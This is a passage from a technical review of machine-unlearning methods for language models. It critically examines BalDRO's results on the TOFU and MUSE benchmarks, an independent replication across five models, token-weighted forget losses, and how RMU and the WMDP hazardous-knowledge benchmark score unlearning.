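Forget quality and model utility rose in every case. When the researchers removed ten authors (200 questions), NPO's forget quality also rose, from 0.628 to 0.713 with BalDRO-G and to 0.965 with BalDRO-DV. SimNPO's rose from 0.466 to 0.713 with BalDRO-G and to 0.866 with BalDRO-DV. With twenty authors, BalDRO-DV still helped about as much, but BalDRO-G's gains were limited.

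They also varied the temperature β and the retain weight λ for NPO with BalDRO-DV. At λ = 1, forget quality was 0.405 for β = 1, 0.990 for β = 2, 0.766 for β = 5 and 0.579 for β = 10. They explain that a small β concentrates training too heavily on the hardest examples, while a large one makes the weights nearly equal. Here is the whole grid, again as largest gaps in fortieths, so lower is better.

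| | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| β = 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| β = 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| β = 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Plain NPO had a gap of 6. BalDRO-DV improved on that in five of the sixteen settings, equaled it in four and was worse in seven, so it helps only with suitable constants.

Applying DRO to the retain loss as well worsened the balance between forgetting and general ability on both benchmarks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the imbalance lies mainly in the forget set. This is plausible because the model has already trained on the retained texts and probably fits most of them well, so a worst-case objective has little to correct.

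### Small steps on forty questions

Shao and colleagues describe the gain over NPO as more than 20%, but a percentage change in a p-value doesn't measure how much more the model has forgotten. On the 1% split, forget quality can take only a few values near the top of the scale, including 0.405, 0.579, 0.766, 0.919 and 0.990, which correspond to gaps of 8/40, 7/40, 6/40, 5/40 and 4/40. A single question can move the score from one value to the next if its truth ratio crosses the point where the gap is largest. Adding BalDRO-G to NPO or SimNPO raised the score by one step, and adding BalDRO-DV to NPO raised it by two.

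Models that have never seen the forget set differ from each other by about as much as the NPO results do. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on 90%, 95% and 99% of TOFU and compared them on the two authors none of them had seen. The model trained on 99% scored 0.766 against the one trained on 90%, and 0.990 against the one trained on 95%. By coincidence, NPO scored 0.766 without BalDRO-DV and 0.990 with it. The base model, which had no TOFU training, scored only 0.165. So all three NPO results on the 1% split are about as good as the test can measure, and their order is weak evidence of which model has forgotten more.

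The paper and its appendix report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to chance. Ly, in *Evaluating BalDRO for LLM Unlearning*, later obtained 0.990 with plain NPO on the same model and split. Tuning may also have inflated the gain. For BalDRO-DV, Shao and colleagues searched over four values of β in addition to the learning rate, batch size and λ, so a full search would give it four times as many chances of a lucky result as NPO.

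That doesn't explain everything. BalDRO-G has no β to tune, and all ten comparisons with exact numbers, six on the 1% split and four on the 5% split, favour BalDRO. Chance also affects the 5% split less, because a single question changes a share by only 1/200. On that split, BalDRO-DV cut the largest gap from 15/200 to 10/200 for NPO and from 17/200 to 12/200 for SimNPO, while BalDRO-G cut both to 14/200. The ten comparisons are far from independent, because they share a model, a benchmark and baseline runs, but they make some real gain in forget quality likely.

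### Remembered answers that hardly affect the score

Even a real gain in forget quality would not show that BalDRO helps with the worst-forgotten answers. Suppose an unlearned model has the same truth ratios as the retrained model on 36 of the 40 questions but remembers the other four answers perfectly. Those four questions can change the share of truth ratios below any given value by at most 4/40, so the model's forget quality is at least 0.990, as good as that of NPO with BalDRO-DV.

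With twelve perfectly remembered answers, forget quality would still be at least 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the 5% split, BalDRO's score of 0.965 is possible even if ten of the 200 answers are intact. BalDRO may not have left any such answers behind, but its forget quality doesn't rule them out.

A more direct test would compare the models on their worst cases, for instance by averaging extraction strength over the four answers that are easiest to extract from each. Shao and colleagues report no such measure, but they do show sample answers to six questions. On one, plain NPO broke down into a string of words beginning with "Blue", while both BalDRO variants gave fluent wrong answers. On another, the original answer was that the author had no known works apart from his books. NPO's answer closely resembled it, while both variants answered differently. These samples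 fit the claim that BalDRO handles difficult examples better. But the researchers selected them, and a model could guess that an author has no other known works without remembering anything.

Forget quality also depends on the wording of the reference answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient ascent to the two-author split with a newer Llama model. Forget quality improved greatly, even though the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. This improvement was misleading, but the score remained far too low to pass as forgetting, so the model correctly failed the test. Forget quality became much worse when the original sentences replaced the reworded ones as reference answers.

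Cho and colleagues propose comparing the whole range of answers from the unlearned and retrained models. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and measure how much less probability each model assigns to the other's answers than to its own. This measure is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. All five methods they tested, including NPO, left a distance much larger than the small distance between two retrained models with different random seeds.

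When asked the profession of one invented author's father, retrained models guessed jobs such as dermatologist or photographer. Models unlearned with NPO gave mostly gibberish and were extremely unlikely to make such natural guesses. Cho and colleagues did not test BalDRO, whose sample answers are more fluent.

### Extraction and membership

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested twelve measures of forgetting. They trained 30 models on data that included the forget facts in some form and 30 on data that did not, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. They also checked whether a good score survived compressing the model or training it further on the forget set. Extraction strength performed best overall. It measures how little of an answer a user must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. The truth ratio separated the two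 groups slightly better but was less robust.

Extraction strength gives the clearest support for BalDRO with NPO and SimNPO. Both variants lowered it to between 0.052 and 0.063, compared with 0.072 for the retrained model. NPO alone had already reduced it from 1.0 to 0.098, which left little room for improvement. These figures are also averages over the forget set, so a few answers could still be easy to extract.

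With SatImp, however, BalDRO-DV more than doubled extraction strength, from 0.204 to 0.452, so answers became easier to extract even though forget quality rose slightly. The SatImp loss for a token of probability p is p^a × (1 − p)^b × log p, where a and b are positive constants. Its maximum is zero, and it approaches zero both when the model is sure of the token and when it has almost forgotten it. A high SatImp loss therefore doesn't always mean that the model remembers the answer, and an objective that favours high losses may give weight to answers that are already mostly forgotten. This can't be the whole explanation, because BalDRO-G ranks answers by the same loss and lowered extraction strength to 0.161. An unstable run could also explain the increase, since each result seems to come from a single run.

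Shao and colleagues also ran membership tests. The simplest one takes a low training loss as a sign that the model has seen an answer before. Its score is the probability that a random forget answer has a lower loss than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance level. The retrained model scored 0.50 and the original model 1.00.

| Loss-based membership score | Alone | With BalDRO-G | With BalDRO-DV |
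|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| SatImp | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

NPO and SimNPO alone already scored close to the retrained model, and BalDRO-DV moved both away from it. Shao and colleagues read the lower scores as stronger suppression of what the model had memorized. But at a score of 0.18, a forget answer looks less familiar than an unseen one in 82% of pairs, so someone who knows this can reverse the test and pick out the forget answer in 82% of pairs. If 40 unseen answers were used for comparison, chance would give a standard deviation of about 0.065 around 0.5. The score of 0.35 is then more than two standard deviations below 0.5 and the score of 0.18 about five, so at least the SimNPO result is very unlikely to be noise.

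Forget quality can miss this kind of over-forgetting because the truth ratio is a quotient. If a model's per-token probabilities for the right and wrong answers fall from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.03 and 0.02, the ratio stays at 0.67 even though both answers are now far less probable than under a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues found the same pattern in other methods. In their comparison, NPO removed memorized answers well and preserved utility almost perfectly but scored only 0.06 out of 1 on membership tests.

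BalDRO was designed to forget hard examples without over-forgetting easy ones, so one would expect its membership scores to stay near 0.5. The shift may occur because BalDRO makes unlearning stronger as well as more even. Suppose half of a batch is untouched, with an NPO gradient factor of 1, and half is nearly forgotten, with a factor of 0.02. The average factor is 0.51 under plain NPO and 1 under BalDRO-G, which drops the nearly forgotten half. BalDRO-G therefore roughly doubles the forget gradient relative to the retain gradient, much as halving λ would. Shao and colleagues searched over λ for every method, which partly controls for this, but they did not compare the methods at equal membership scores or equal total forgetting.

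A membership score below 0.5 is not in itself a failure for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability. But the low scores suggest that BalDRO further reduced the probability of typical forget answers, which is different from making the model forget the slowest-to-unlearn answers as thoroughly as the rest.

### News articles and Harry Potter

MUSE uses real texts. Lee and colleagues built its News part from BBC articles published after August 2023. They divided the articles at random into a set to forget, a set to retain and an unseen set for comparison. In the Books part, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain fan-written encyclopedia pages about them.

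The benchmark tests whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. For both, the score is the overlap in wording with the right text. It also includes a membership measure:

PrivLeak = 100 × (membership score − retrained model's score) / retrained model's score

The membership score here is reversed from the one above, so it is near 0 when the forget texts look like training data. PrivLeak is therefore about −100 for a model that still clearly retains the texts, about 0 for one that resembles the retrained model, and strongly positive for one that has over-unlearned them.

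| MUSE News | Questions on retained articles | Questions on forget articles | Word-for-word recall | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.555 | 0.644 | 0.579 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 0.560 | 0.328 | 0.202 | −4.7 |
| NPO | 0.455 | 0.598 | 0.426 | −90.8 |
| NPO + BalDRO-G | 0.463 | 0.581 | 0.383 | −65.7 |
| NPO + BalDRO-DV | 0.459 | 0.575 | 0.393 | −69.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.412 | 0.581 | 0.383 | −99.9 |
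| SimNPO + BalDRO-G | 0.427 | 0.594 | 0.419 | −99.9 |
| SimNPO + BalDRO-DV | 0.457 | 0.567 | 0.183 | +100.4 |

BalDRO improved NPO on every measure here, but the model still answered most of the questions it should have forgotten. Retraining would have lowered its score on those questions by 0.316. NPO alone achieved 15% of that reduction, and adding BalDRO-DV raised this to 22%. The balance between easy and hard examples is a secondary problem when the model has forgotten so little. All three NPO models also lost about a sixth or more of their ability to answer questions about retained articles.

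The results with SimNPO were less consistent. On News, BalDRO-G made both kinds of forgetting slightly worse. BalDRO-DV cut word-for-word recall by half, but moved PrivLeak from −99.9 to +100.4, which means a membership test could still identify almost every forget article, now because it looked too unfamiliar rather than too familiar. On Books, BalDRO-DV left SimNPO's score on the forget questions unchanged at 0.301 and lowered its score on the retained material from 0.597 to 0.539.

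PrivLeak also varies greatly between studies. *GROM* (2026) reports a value above +100 for NPO on MUSE News, where Shao and colleagues measured −91, so the same method can severely under-forget or severely over-forget depending on the settings. *GROM*'s own method, which edits the model without fine-tuning, reaches −3.8. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying membership test is sensitive to the choice of evaluation texts. A gain from −91 to −66 is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs.

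### From private facts to hazardous knowledge

All the texts in these experiments stand in for private or copyrighted material. Shao and colleagues motivate BalDRO mainly with the right to have personal data deleted, and on their main measures a model scores better the more closely it resembles a retrained model. They did not test BalDRO on hazardous knowledge or try to recover forgotten answers by further training.

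The difference in data could matter a great deal for BalDRO, because its objective depends on how unevenly a model unlearns the examples. Maini and colleagues taught their models about the invented authors in five passes through one small data set, so no author appeared much more often than another. A language model learns hazardous facts during its original training, where one fact may appear in thousands of documents and another in a single paper. If repetition makes facts harder to unlearn, the speed of unlearning should vary more among hazardous facts than it does on TOFU, which would give BalDRO more to correct.

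Its weights would then also be more uneven. That would help if the text that resists unlearning is hazardous, but it would also worsen the damage from harmless texts in the forget set.

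## BalDRO repeated on five language models

Shao and colleagues tested BalDRO on one language model, Llama-2-7B. Ly then tested the BalDRO-DV variant on that model and four others, in a small individual project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. Ly adapted the published BalDRO code and used only the smallest TOFU task, in which the model must forget two authors. This appears to be the only independent test of BalDRO so far.

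### Forget quality, utility and gibberish

Each cell gives the score for NPO alone and then for NPO with BalDRO-DV at β = 2.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Gibberish rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.990 / 0.097 | 0.555 / 0.532 | 0.792 / 0.753 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.405 / 0.165 | 0.483 / 0.553 | 0.925 / 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.054 / 0.990 | 0.573 / 0.675 | 0.923 / 0.903 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.003 / 0.029 | 0.332 / 0.453 | 0.876 / 0.931 |
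| Mistral-7B | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.448 | 0.893 / 0.933 |

BalDRO made forgetting much worse on Llama-2-7B and much better on Llama-3.1-8B, but it didn't change which models passed the usual threshold of 0.05. The three Llama models passed with and without it, and Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B failed both times. Llama-3.1-8B only just passed under plain NPO, since the next lower possible score is 0.029.

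Utility improved on four of the five models. On Mistral-7B, NPO alone destroyed the model's general ability. BalDRO prevented this but achieved almost no forgetting.

The gibberish rate is hard to interpret because its scale may be reversed. It comes from a classifier meant to estimate how many answers about the forgotten authors make no sense. Llama-3.2-1B has a rate of 0.925 under NPO, but the sample answer that Ly prints from it is a fluent sentence with a wrong name. The gibberish rates also look much more like the fluency scores that Shao and colleagues report, where higher is better, of 0.82 for NPO and 0.89 for the original model.

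### Short runs and small batches

Ly calls the results preliminary because the runs were short and the hyperparameter search was narrow. With 40 questions, batches of 16 and two epochs, each run had only about five or six parameter updates. At the first update, all the NPO losses are equal, so BalDRO's reweighting has no effect.

On Llama-2-7B, the gradient norms exploded during the BalDRO run, so Ly warns against reading the drop from 0.990 to 0.097 as evidence that BalDRO harms NPO. The weights alone could hardly have caused the explosion, because they add up to 1 and so the reweighted forget gradient can't be longer than the longest single-example gradient. A learning rate too high for this model is a more likely cause.

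Ly also applied DRO to the retain loss in the BalDRO runs, with a temperature of 1, which is a second difference from the NPO runs. Shao and colleagues had found that this worsens the balance between forgetting and utility, but Ly suggests that it may explain the better utility on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Memory limits may have switched off the reweighting on the three largest models. A GPU that cannot hold 16 examples at once can process them in several passes and add up the gradients before each update. Ly processed two examples per pass on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, but only one on the other three models, and considers the learning signal equivalent. That is true of an average loss. But for a single example with loss f, the BalDRO-DV objective is

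β log exp(f/β) = f

which is plain NPO. The same cancellation removes DRO from the retain loss. Unless the code pooled the losses from all 16 examples before calculating the weights, BalDRO did nothing on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B or Mistral-7B. The jump from 0.054 to 0.990 would then reflect some other difference between the runs, perhaps just chance.

With two examples per pass, the reweighting works but is mild. At Ly's settings, an untouched answer paired with a completely forgotten one gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half. BalDRO could reweight examples on only two models, the same two on which forget quality fell, but the reweighting seems too weak to explain how far it fell on Llama-2-7B. A program can reweight across all 16 examples by first computing their losses without gradients, then fixing the weights and making the usual passes. This requires one extra forward pass per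 example.

The results for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B have a further weakness. No public versions of these models trained on TOFU existed, so Ly fine-tuned them on the full data set. Measuring forget quality also requires a version trained without the two authors, and Ly doesn't mention making one. If the test used a retrained model from another family, the low scores would be weak evidence about forgetting.

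### Losses that weight individual tokens

Ly also replaced NPO with two losses that weight each token separately. They come from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, who trace the instability of gradient ascent to its gradient. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. A token whose probability has fallen to 1% therefore gets a factor of 100, and gradient ascent pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten. To counter this, the forget loss of an answer becomes the sum of w × log p over its tokens, where p is now the probability of one token given the text before it. Two choices for the weight w are

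WGA: w = p^a

TNPO: w = 2p^γ/(p^γ + p₀^γ)

WGA stands for weighted gradient ascent. With a = 1, its weight cancels the division by p, and a larger a makes the update shrink as the model forgets the token.

Token-wise NPO (TNPO) applies NPO's gradient factor to each token instead of to the whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if a single name becomes a hundred times less likely, the whole answer does too. At γ = 1, NPO then cuts the gradient on every token to about 2%, while TNPO cuts it only on the name.

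SatImp multiplies the WGA weight by (1 − p)^b to lower the weight of tokens the model is nearly sure of, many of which are words like "the". Yang and colleagues set a = 5 and b = 1, so the weight is highest when the token's probability p is 5/6.

The WGA formula can describe two algorithms. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) treats the weight as a constant at each step, so training always pushes the token's probability down. Yüce and colleagues treat the weight as part of the loss, so training stops lowering a token's probability at 37% for a = 1 and at 82% for a = 5. Wang and colleagues used a = 5 on most tasks, and their models forgot a great deal, which makes sense only if the weights were constants.

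### BalDRO with WGA and TNPO

On Llama-2-7B, forget quality was 0.579 with WGA and 0.766 with TNPO, and adding BalDRO at β = 2 changed neither. With TNPO, utility and the gibberish rate also stayed the same to three decimal places. This is surprising because the runs should have differed in both the forget and the retain weights.

At β = 0.5, BalDRO lowered TNPO's forget quality from 0.766 to 0.579, which is one step on the scale for 40 questions. The gibberish rate fell from 0.657 to 0.498. If this rate actually measures fluency, so that lower is worse, its fall is more worrying than the drop in forget quality.

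Ly suggests that TNPO already adapts to each token's difficulty, which leaves little variation between answers for DRO to use. Ly's explanation for WGA is that it has no reference model, so the losses of all answers fall at about the same rate. This explanation is weaker, because SimNPO also has no reference model, and Shao and colleagues improved its forget quality with BalDRO.

### What the temperature does to small differences

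A short expansion shows when BalDRO-DV can have an effect. Let m be the mean forget loss, V the variance, and dᵢ = fᵢ − m the distance of example i from the mean. Taking m out of the objective gives

β log(mean of exp(fᵢ/β)) = m + β log(mean of exp(dᵢ/β))

If the distances are small compared with β, exp(dᵢ/β) is about 1 + dᵢ/β + dᵢ²/(2β²). The dᵢ average to zero, so the mean of this expression is 1 + V/(2β²). Since log(1 + x) is about x for small x, the result is

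BalDRO-DV objective ≈ m + V/(2β)

To the same accuracy, the weight of example i is (1 + dᵢ/β)/n. The second term is negligible when the losses are nearly equal or when β is much larger than their differences. BalDRO is then effectively ordinary training on the average loss.

Suppose that, under NPO with γ = 1, half the answers are untouched and the other half are completely forgotten. Their losses are 2 log 2 = 1.386 and 0, with a mean of 0.693 and a variance of 0.480. At β = 2, the approximation gives 0.693 + 0.120 = 0.813, and the exact value is 0.811. With γ = 0.1, the untouched answers have a loss of 13.86, and the approximation gives 18.9, which is more than the highest loss. The exact value is 12.5. β = 2 is no longer large relative to these losses, and the objective is close to the maximum.

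The next table compares the losses by their range, the difference between the highest and lowest loss an answer normally has during unlearning. The last two columns show how many times as much weight BalDRO-DV can give an answer at the top of that range as one at the bottom. For TNPO and WGA, the figures assume that the code averages over tokens and that the model was nearly sure of each token at the start.

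| Forget loss | Range | Weight ratio at β = 2 | Weight ratio at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, γ = 0.1 | 13.9 | 1,024 | about a trillion |
| NPO, γ = 0.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 256 |
| NPO, γ = 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| TNPO, γ = 1 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| WGA, a = 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| WGA, a = 5 | 0.07 | 1.04 | 1.2 |

Ly used γ = 1 for NPO and TNPO and a = 1 for WGA. If the token losses are averaged, BalDRO at β = 2 could therefore hardly distinguish between answers under TNPO or WGA, however unevenly the model forgot them, which is enough to explain the null result. However, Ly's written formulas add up the token losses, which would make the range of losses for a 40-token answer 40 times as large. The weights could then have been very uneven at β = 2, so the lack of any change suggests that the code averages the token losses or that the answers' losses stayed close together.

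Shao and colleagues got their best result with β = 2. If they used γ = 0.1, a common choice for NPO, a run with γ = 1 would need β = 0.2 to match their weight ratio of 1,024.

Lowering β would not be enough for WGA and TNPO because, as with SatImp, a high loss does not always mean that the answer is still likely. Under WGA with a = 1, a token at 99% probability has a loss of −0.01, a token at 37% has −0.37, and a token at 1% has −0.05. A small β would therefore also put extra weight on answers that are already very unlikely, which may be why β = 0.5 did not help TNPO. A developer could avoid this by calculating the DRO weights from a separate score, such as the average log-probability per token, and keeping WGA or TNPO as the training loss.

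Fixing the radius ρ of the KL ball instead of β would solve the problem of scale. In the same approximation, the best temperature for a given radius is √(V/(2ρ)), and the objective becomes

m + √(2ρV)

If β is set in proportion to the standard deviation of the losses, doubling every loss also doubles β and leaves the weights unchanged, but β then changes during training. A simpler option is to record the losses in a trial run and fix β near their standard deviation. An example with a loss one standard deviation above the mean then gets about 2.7 times the weight of an example at the mean.

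### The same losses in other studies

Several groups have tested these losses on the task Ly used, removing 1% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B. Their forget-quality scores without BalDRO vary widely.

| Forget loss | Ly | Shao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Koh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.990 | 0.766 | 0.266 | 0.579 | 0.766 |
| TNPO | 0.766 | – | 0.919 | – | 0.097 |
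| WGA | 0.579 | – | 0.919 | 0.266 | 0.054 |
| SatImp | – | 0.001 | – | 0.266 | 0.405 |

NPO is best in Ly's runs and worst in those of Wang and colleagues, which may be partly due to tuning. After a search, Wang and colleagues set a = 5 for WGA and γ = 4 for TNPO, while Ly left both at 1. Wang and colleagues also trained for five epochs at a fifth of Ly's learning rate. NPO alone ranges from 0.266 to 0.990 across the five groups, a much wider span than the improvement from 0.766 to 0.990 that Shao and colleagues obtained by adding BalDRO.

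The ranking also depends on the measure. Yüce and colleagues tuned every method with an automated search, had a language model judge the answers, and found that several older methods did markedly better than earlier papers had reported. When they removed a tenth of the fictional authors in TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B, the net score (forgetting minus damage) was 75.6 for SatImp, 62.1 for WGA and 43.0 for NPO. When they removed real public figures from another model, WGA scored higher than SatImp, 51.9 to 48.0.

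Koh and colleagues propose a different weight, the entropy of the model's prediction at each token. Entropy is high where many continuations are plausible, as with a name, and low where the next word is obvious. On Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, their method gave the best average forget quality. On the 1-billion-parameter model, however, Yüce and colleagues measured its net score at 39.4, below WGA at 41.5 and SatImp at 60.7. Neither group tested BalDRO.

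BalDRO weights whole answers, but some evidence suggests that weighting individual tokens works better. Yang and colleagues compared weights at several levels and found that token weights generally balanced forgetting and retention better than example weights. Their example weights came from a fixed formula rather than from DRO, so the comparison with BalDRO is indirect.

Koh and colleagues also measured the probability that unlearned models assign to the tokens carrying the actual answer. On Llama-3.2-1B with 1% of TOFU removed, TNPO had a forget quality of 0.766, well above the threshold. But the model gave those tokens an average probability of 97%, compared with 95% before unlearning and 40% in the retrained model.

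## The WMDP benchmark and the removal of hazardous knowledge

Experiments on invented authors do not show whether a worst-case objective would help remove knowledge that could hurt people. The main public test of such knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Testing BalDRO on WMDP would reveal little about the items a model forgot least, because researchers normally score the benchmark by the share of right answers, an average that hides differences between items.

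### Questions and forget texts

The final version of WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, the writers chose knowledge that leads up to a hazard, lies close to it or forms one component of it, and they removed any questions the experts flagged as sensitive. The removed questions included 122 on biology, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test.

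Li and colleagues used the questions only to test what a model knows and collected separate forget texts for training, because the aim is to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using a limited sample of texts. The biology texts are research papers that the question writers had used. The cybersecurity texts are passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, which the researchers found by keyword and kept only if a language model rated them at least 9 out of 10 for detailed offensive content. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

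### RMU and its scores

The method published with WMDP is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's internal state instead of its answers. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a vector of numbers. Let h(t) be the vector for token t at one chosen layer and h₀(t) the same vector in the original model. Let u be a random vector of length 1, chosen once before training, and c a constant. Then

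forget loss = mean over tokens of |h(t) − c·u|²

retain loss = mean over tokens of |h(t) − h₀(t)|²

The forget loss pulls the vectors for hazardous text toward one long, meaningless vector that later layers cannot use, while the retain loss keeps the vectors for ordinary text close to their original values. Training changes only three layers and alternates between biology and cybersecurity texts. Li and colleagues found that RMU works by making the vectors for hazardous text longer, and that the vectors' direction hardly matters.

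Like NPO's, RMU's forget loss cannot fall below zero, but it starts high for every forget text, whether or not the model knows the content. An objective that targeted the highest RMU losses would therefore concentrate on the texts that take longest to scramble, which may not be the ones the model knows best.

The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad exam with 57 subjects, and the last two rows are subjects within it.

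| Accuracy (%), before / after RMU | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 / 31.2 | 75.3 / 30.7 | 74.8 / 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 / 28.2 | 49.7 / 29.0 | 52.0 / 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8 / 45.8 | 58.6 / 55.4 | 55.2 / 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 / 57.1 | 72.6 / 70.6 | 68.2 / 67.1 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 / 25.9 | 57.2 / 22.3 | 50.0 / 34.3 |
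| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 / 45.0 | 84.0 / 46.0 | 80.0 / 58.0 |

Researchers in 2026 still compare new methods with RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023. In November, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported that a method called UUE reached lower biology and cybersecurity scores than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the even smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Random guessing gives a score of 25%, so if RMU does as well on Zephyr as it did in 2024, a new method can lower the biology score by only about six more points and the cybersecurity score by about three before reaching that level.

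### What the remaining right answers contain

Even with average accuracy this close to chance, the unlearned model could retain a few pieces of hazardous knowledge, so a developer may want to look at the questions it still answers correctly. Most of those correct answers are probably not due to retained hazardous knowledge.

Many of Zephyr's correct biology answers after RMU are lucky guesses. Suppose the model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a 25% chance of being right. Its accuracy of 0.312 then equals 0.25 + 0.75k, so k = 0.083. It would answer about 105 of the 1,273 questions correctly without guessing and another 292 by luck, which is nearly three-quarters of its correct answers.

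Other questions test knowledge that the forget texts do not contain. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) present a method that finds the least predictable tokens in each forget text and trains the model to stop producing them. The method lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points, compared with 16 for RMU in the table above. To find out why, they searched the forget texts for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, excluding very common words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

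A question and a forget text can share a word without covering the same knowledge, so Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches. The forget text would have helped with the question in only one of them. In another, the question was about an address in a computer's memory and the text was about a network address. A third question was about the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than recall.

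From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget texts teach 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. One-fifth of 46.1% is 9%, however, and five matches are too few to support either figure. The 95% confidence interval for the share of genuine matches runs from 0.5% to 72%, so the texts could teach anywhere from 0.2% to 33% of the questions. The keyword search can also miss texts that teach the answer in other words, and Hu and colleagues did not read any biology matches. They have a reason to play down WMDP, since their method does poorly on it. Still, unless the search missed a great deal, the forget texts do not cover most of the cybersecurity questions.

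Hu and colleagues treat the mismatch between the forget texts and the benchmark's questions as a failed assumption of the benchmark. But Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalize beyond the texts, so some mismatch is deliberate. It is still an obstacle for a worst-case objective, because BalDRO and similar methods can only shift weight among the forget texts and so can't target a question that none of those texts bears on.

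Shortcuts account for more of the right answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. They then gave three language models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the total. If the three had guessed independently at random, they would all have been right on about 20.

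O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. These models show roughly how a retrained model would do on WMDP.

| Accuracy on WMDP biology (%) | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weaker filter | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Stronger filter | 49.1 | 34.7 |

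The filtered models still got about half of the shortcut questions right, so a right answer there is poor evidence of hazardous knowledge. Their 34 to 35% on the other questions may not reflect remaining knowledge either, because O'Brien and colleagues' figures imply that Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models that saw only the options, got 33.5% of them right.

The tail also includes general science that the model needs for other tasks. A worst-case objective would push strongly to remove this knowledge, and RMU's usual retain set would do little to protect it. Li and colleagues use Wikipedia articles for that set because RMU worked better when the retain and forget texts had little in common. As a result, Zephyr's score on ordinary virology fell to chance. The forget and retain terms hardly conflict in training, but only because the retain set contains so little of the science that a biologist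 would need.

RMU's low scores may reflect damage to the model as well as missing knowledge. Zephyr scored 31% on biology after RMU, while the filtered models scored 40 to 41% and picking the longest option gives 46%. A model that only lacked the knowledge could still use such shortcuts. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they applied circuit breaking to their own unfiltered model. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal state on hazardous text. It led to lower multiple-choice scores than filtering, but slightly higher scores when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Circuit breaking also stopped filtered models from using a passage that contained the answer.

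### Why right-or-wrong scores hide the tail

CVaR on WMDP behaves as it does for a classifier's errors. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and p now stands for the share of right answers, then

CVaR = the smaller of 1 and p/α

This never falls as p rises, so CVaR can turn a difference in average accuracy into a tie but can't reverse the ranking. With four options, ties are normal because even a model without the relevant knowledge has p near 0.25. At α = 0.1, the original Zephyr, Zephyr after RMU and random guessing all have a CVaR of 1.

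The same holds for a much wider class of objectives. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves it for DRO with a divergence ball around equal weights. When each example counts only as right or wrong, the worst-case risk depends on the model only through its average risk. The model with the lower average also has the lower worst case, unless both worst cases have already reached 1. For KL-based DRO at a fixed temperature, the proof takes one line. A right answer contributes exp(1/β) to the mean and a wrong one contributes 1, so the objective is

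β log(1 − p + p × exp(1/β))

which rises with p. These objectives treat all questions alike apart from their scores, so if all the right answers have the same score, only their number can matter. A tail objective needs either graded scores or groups that distinguish some questions from others.

### Graded scores

O'Brien and colleagues also use a second version of the biology test, which comes close to a graded score. The model sees only the question, and they calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, corrected for length. This works for only 1,076 of the questions, because the rest don't make sense without the options. The filtered models scored at chance on this version, so it seems to remove most of the shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues mark a question as right if the correct answer is the most probable of the four, so each question still scores 0 or 1. A developer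 interested in the tail could keep the probabilities instead.

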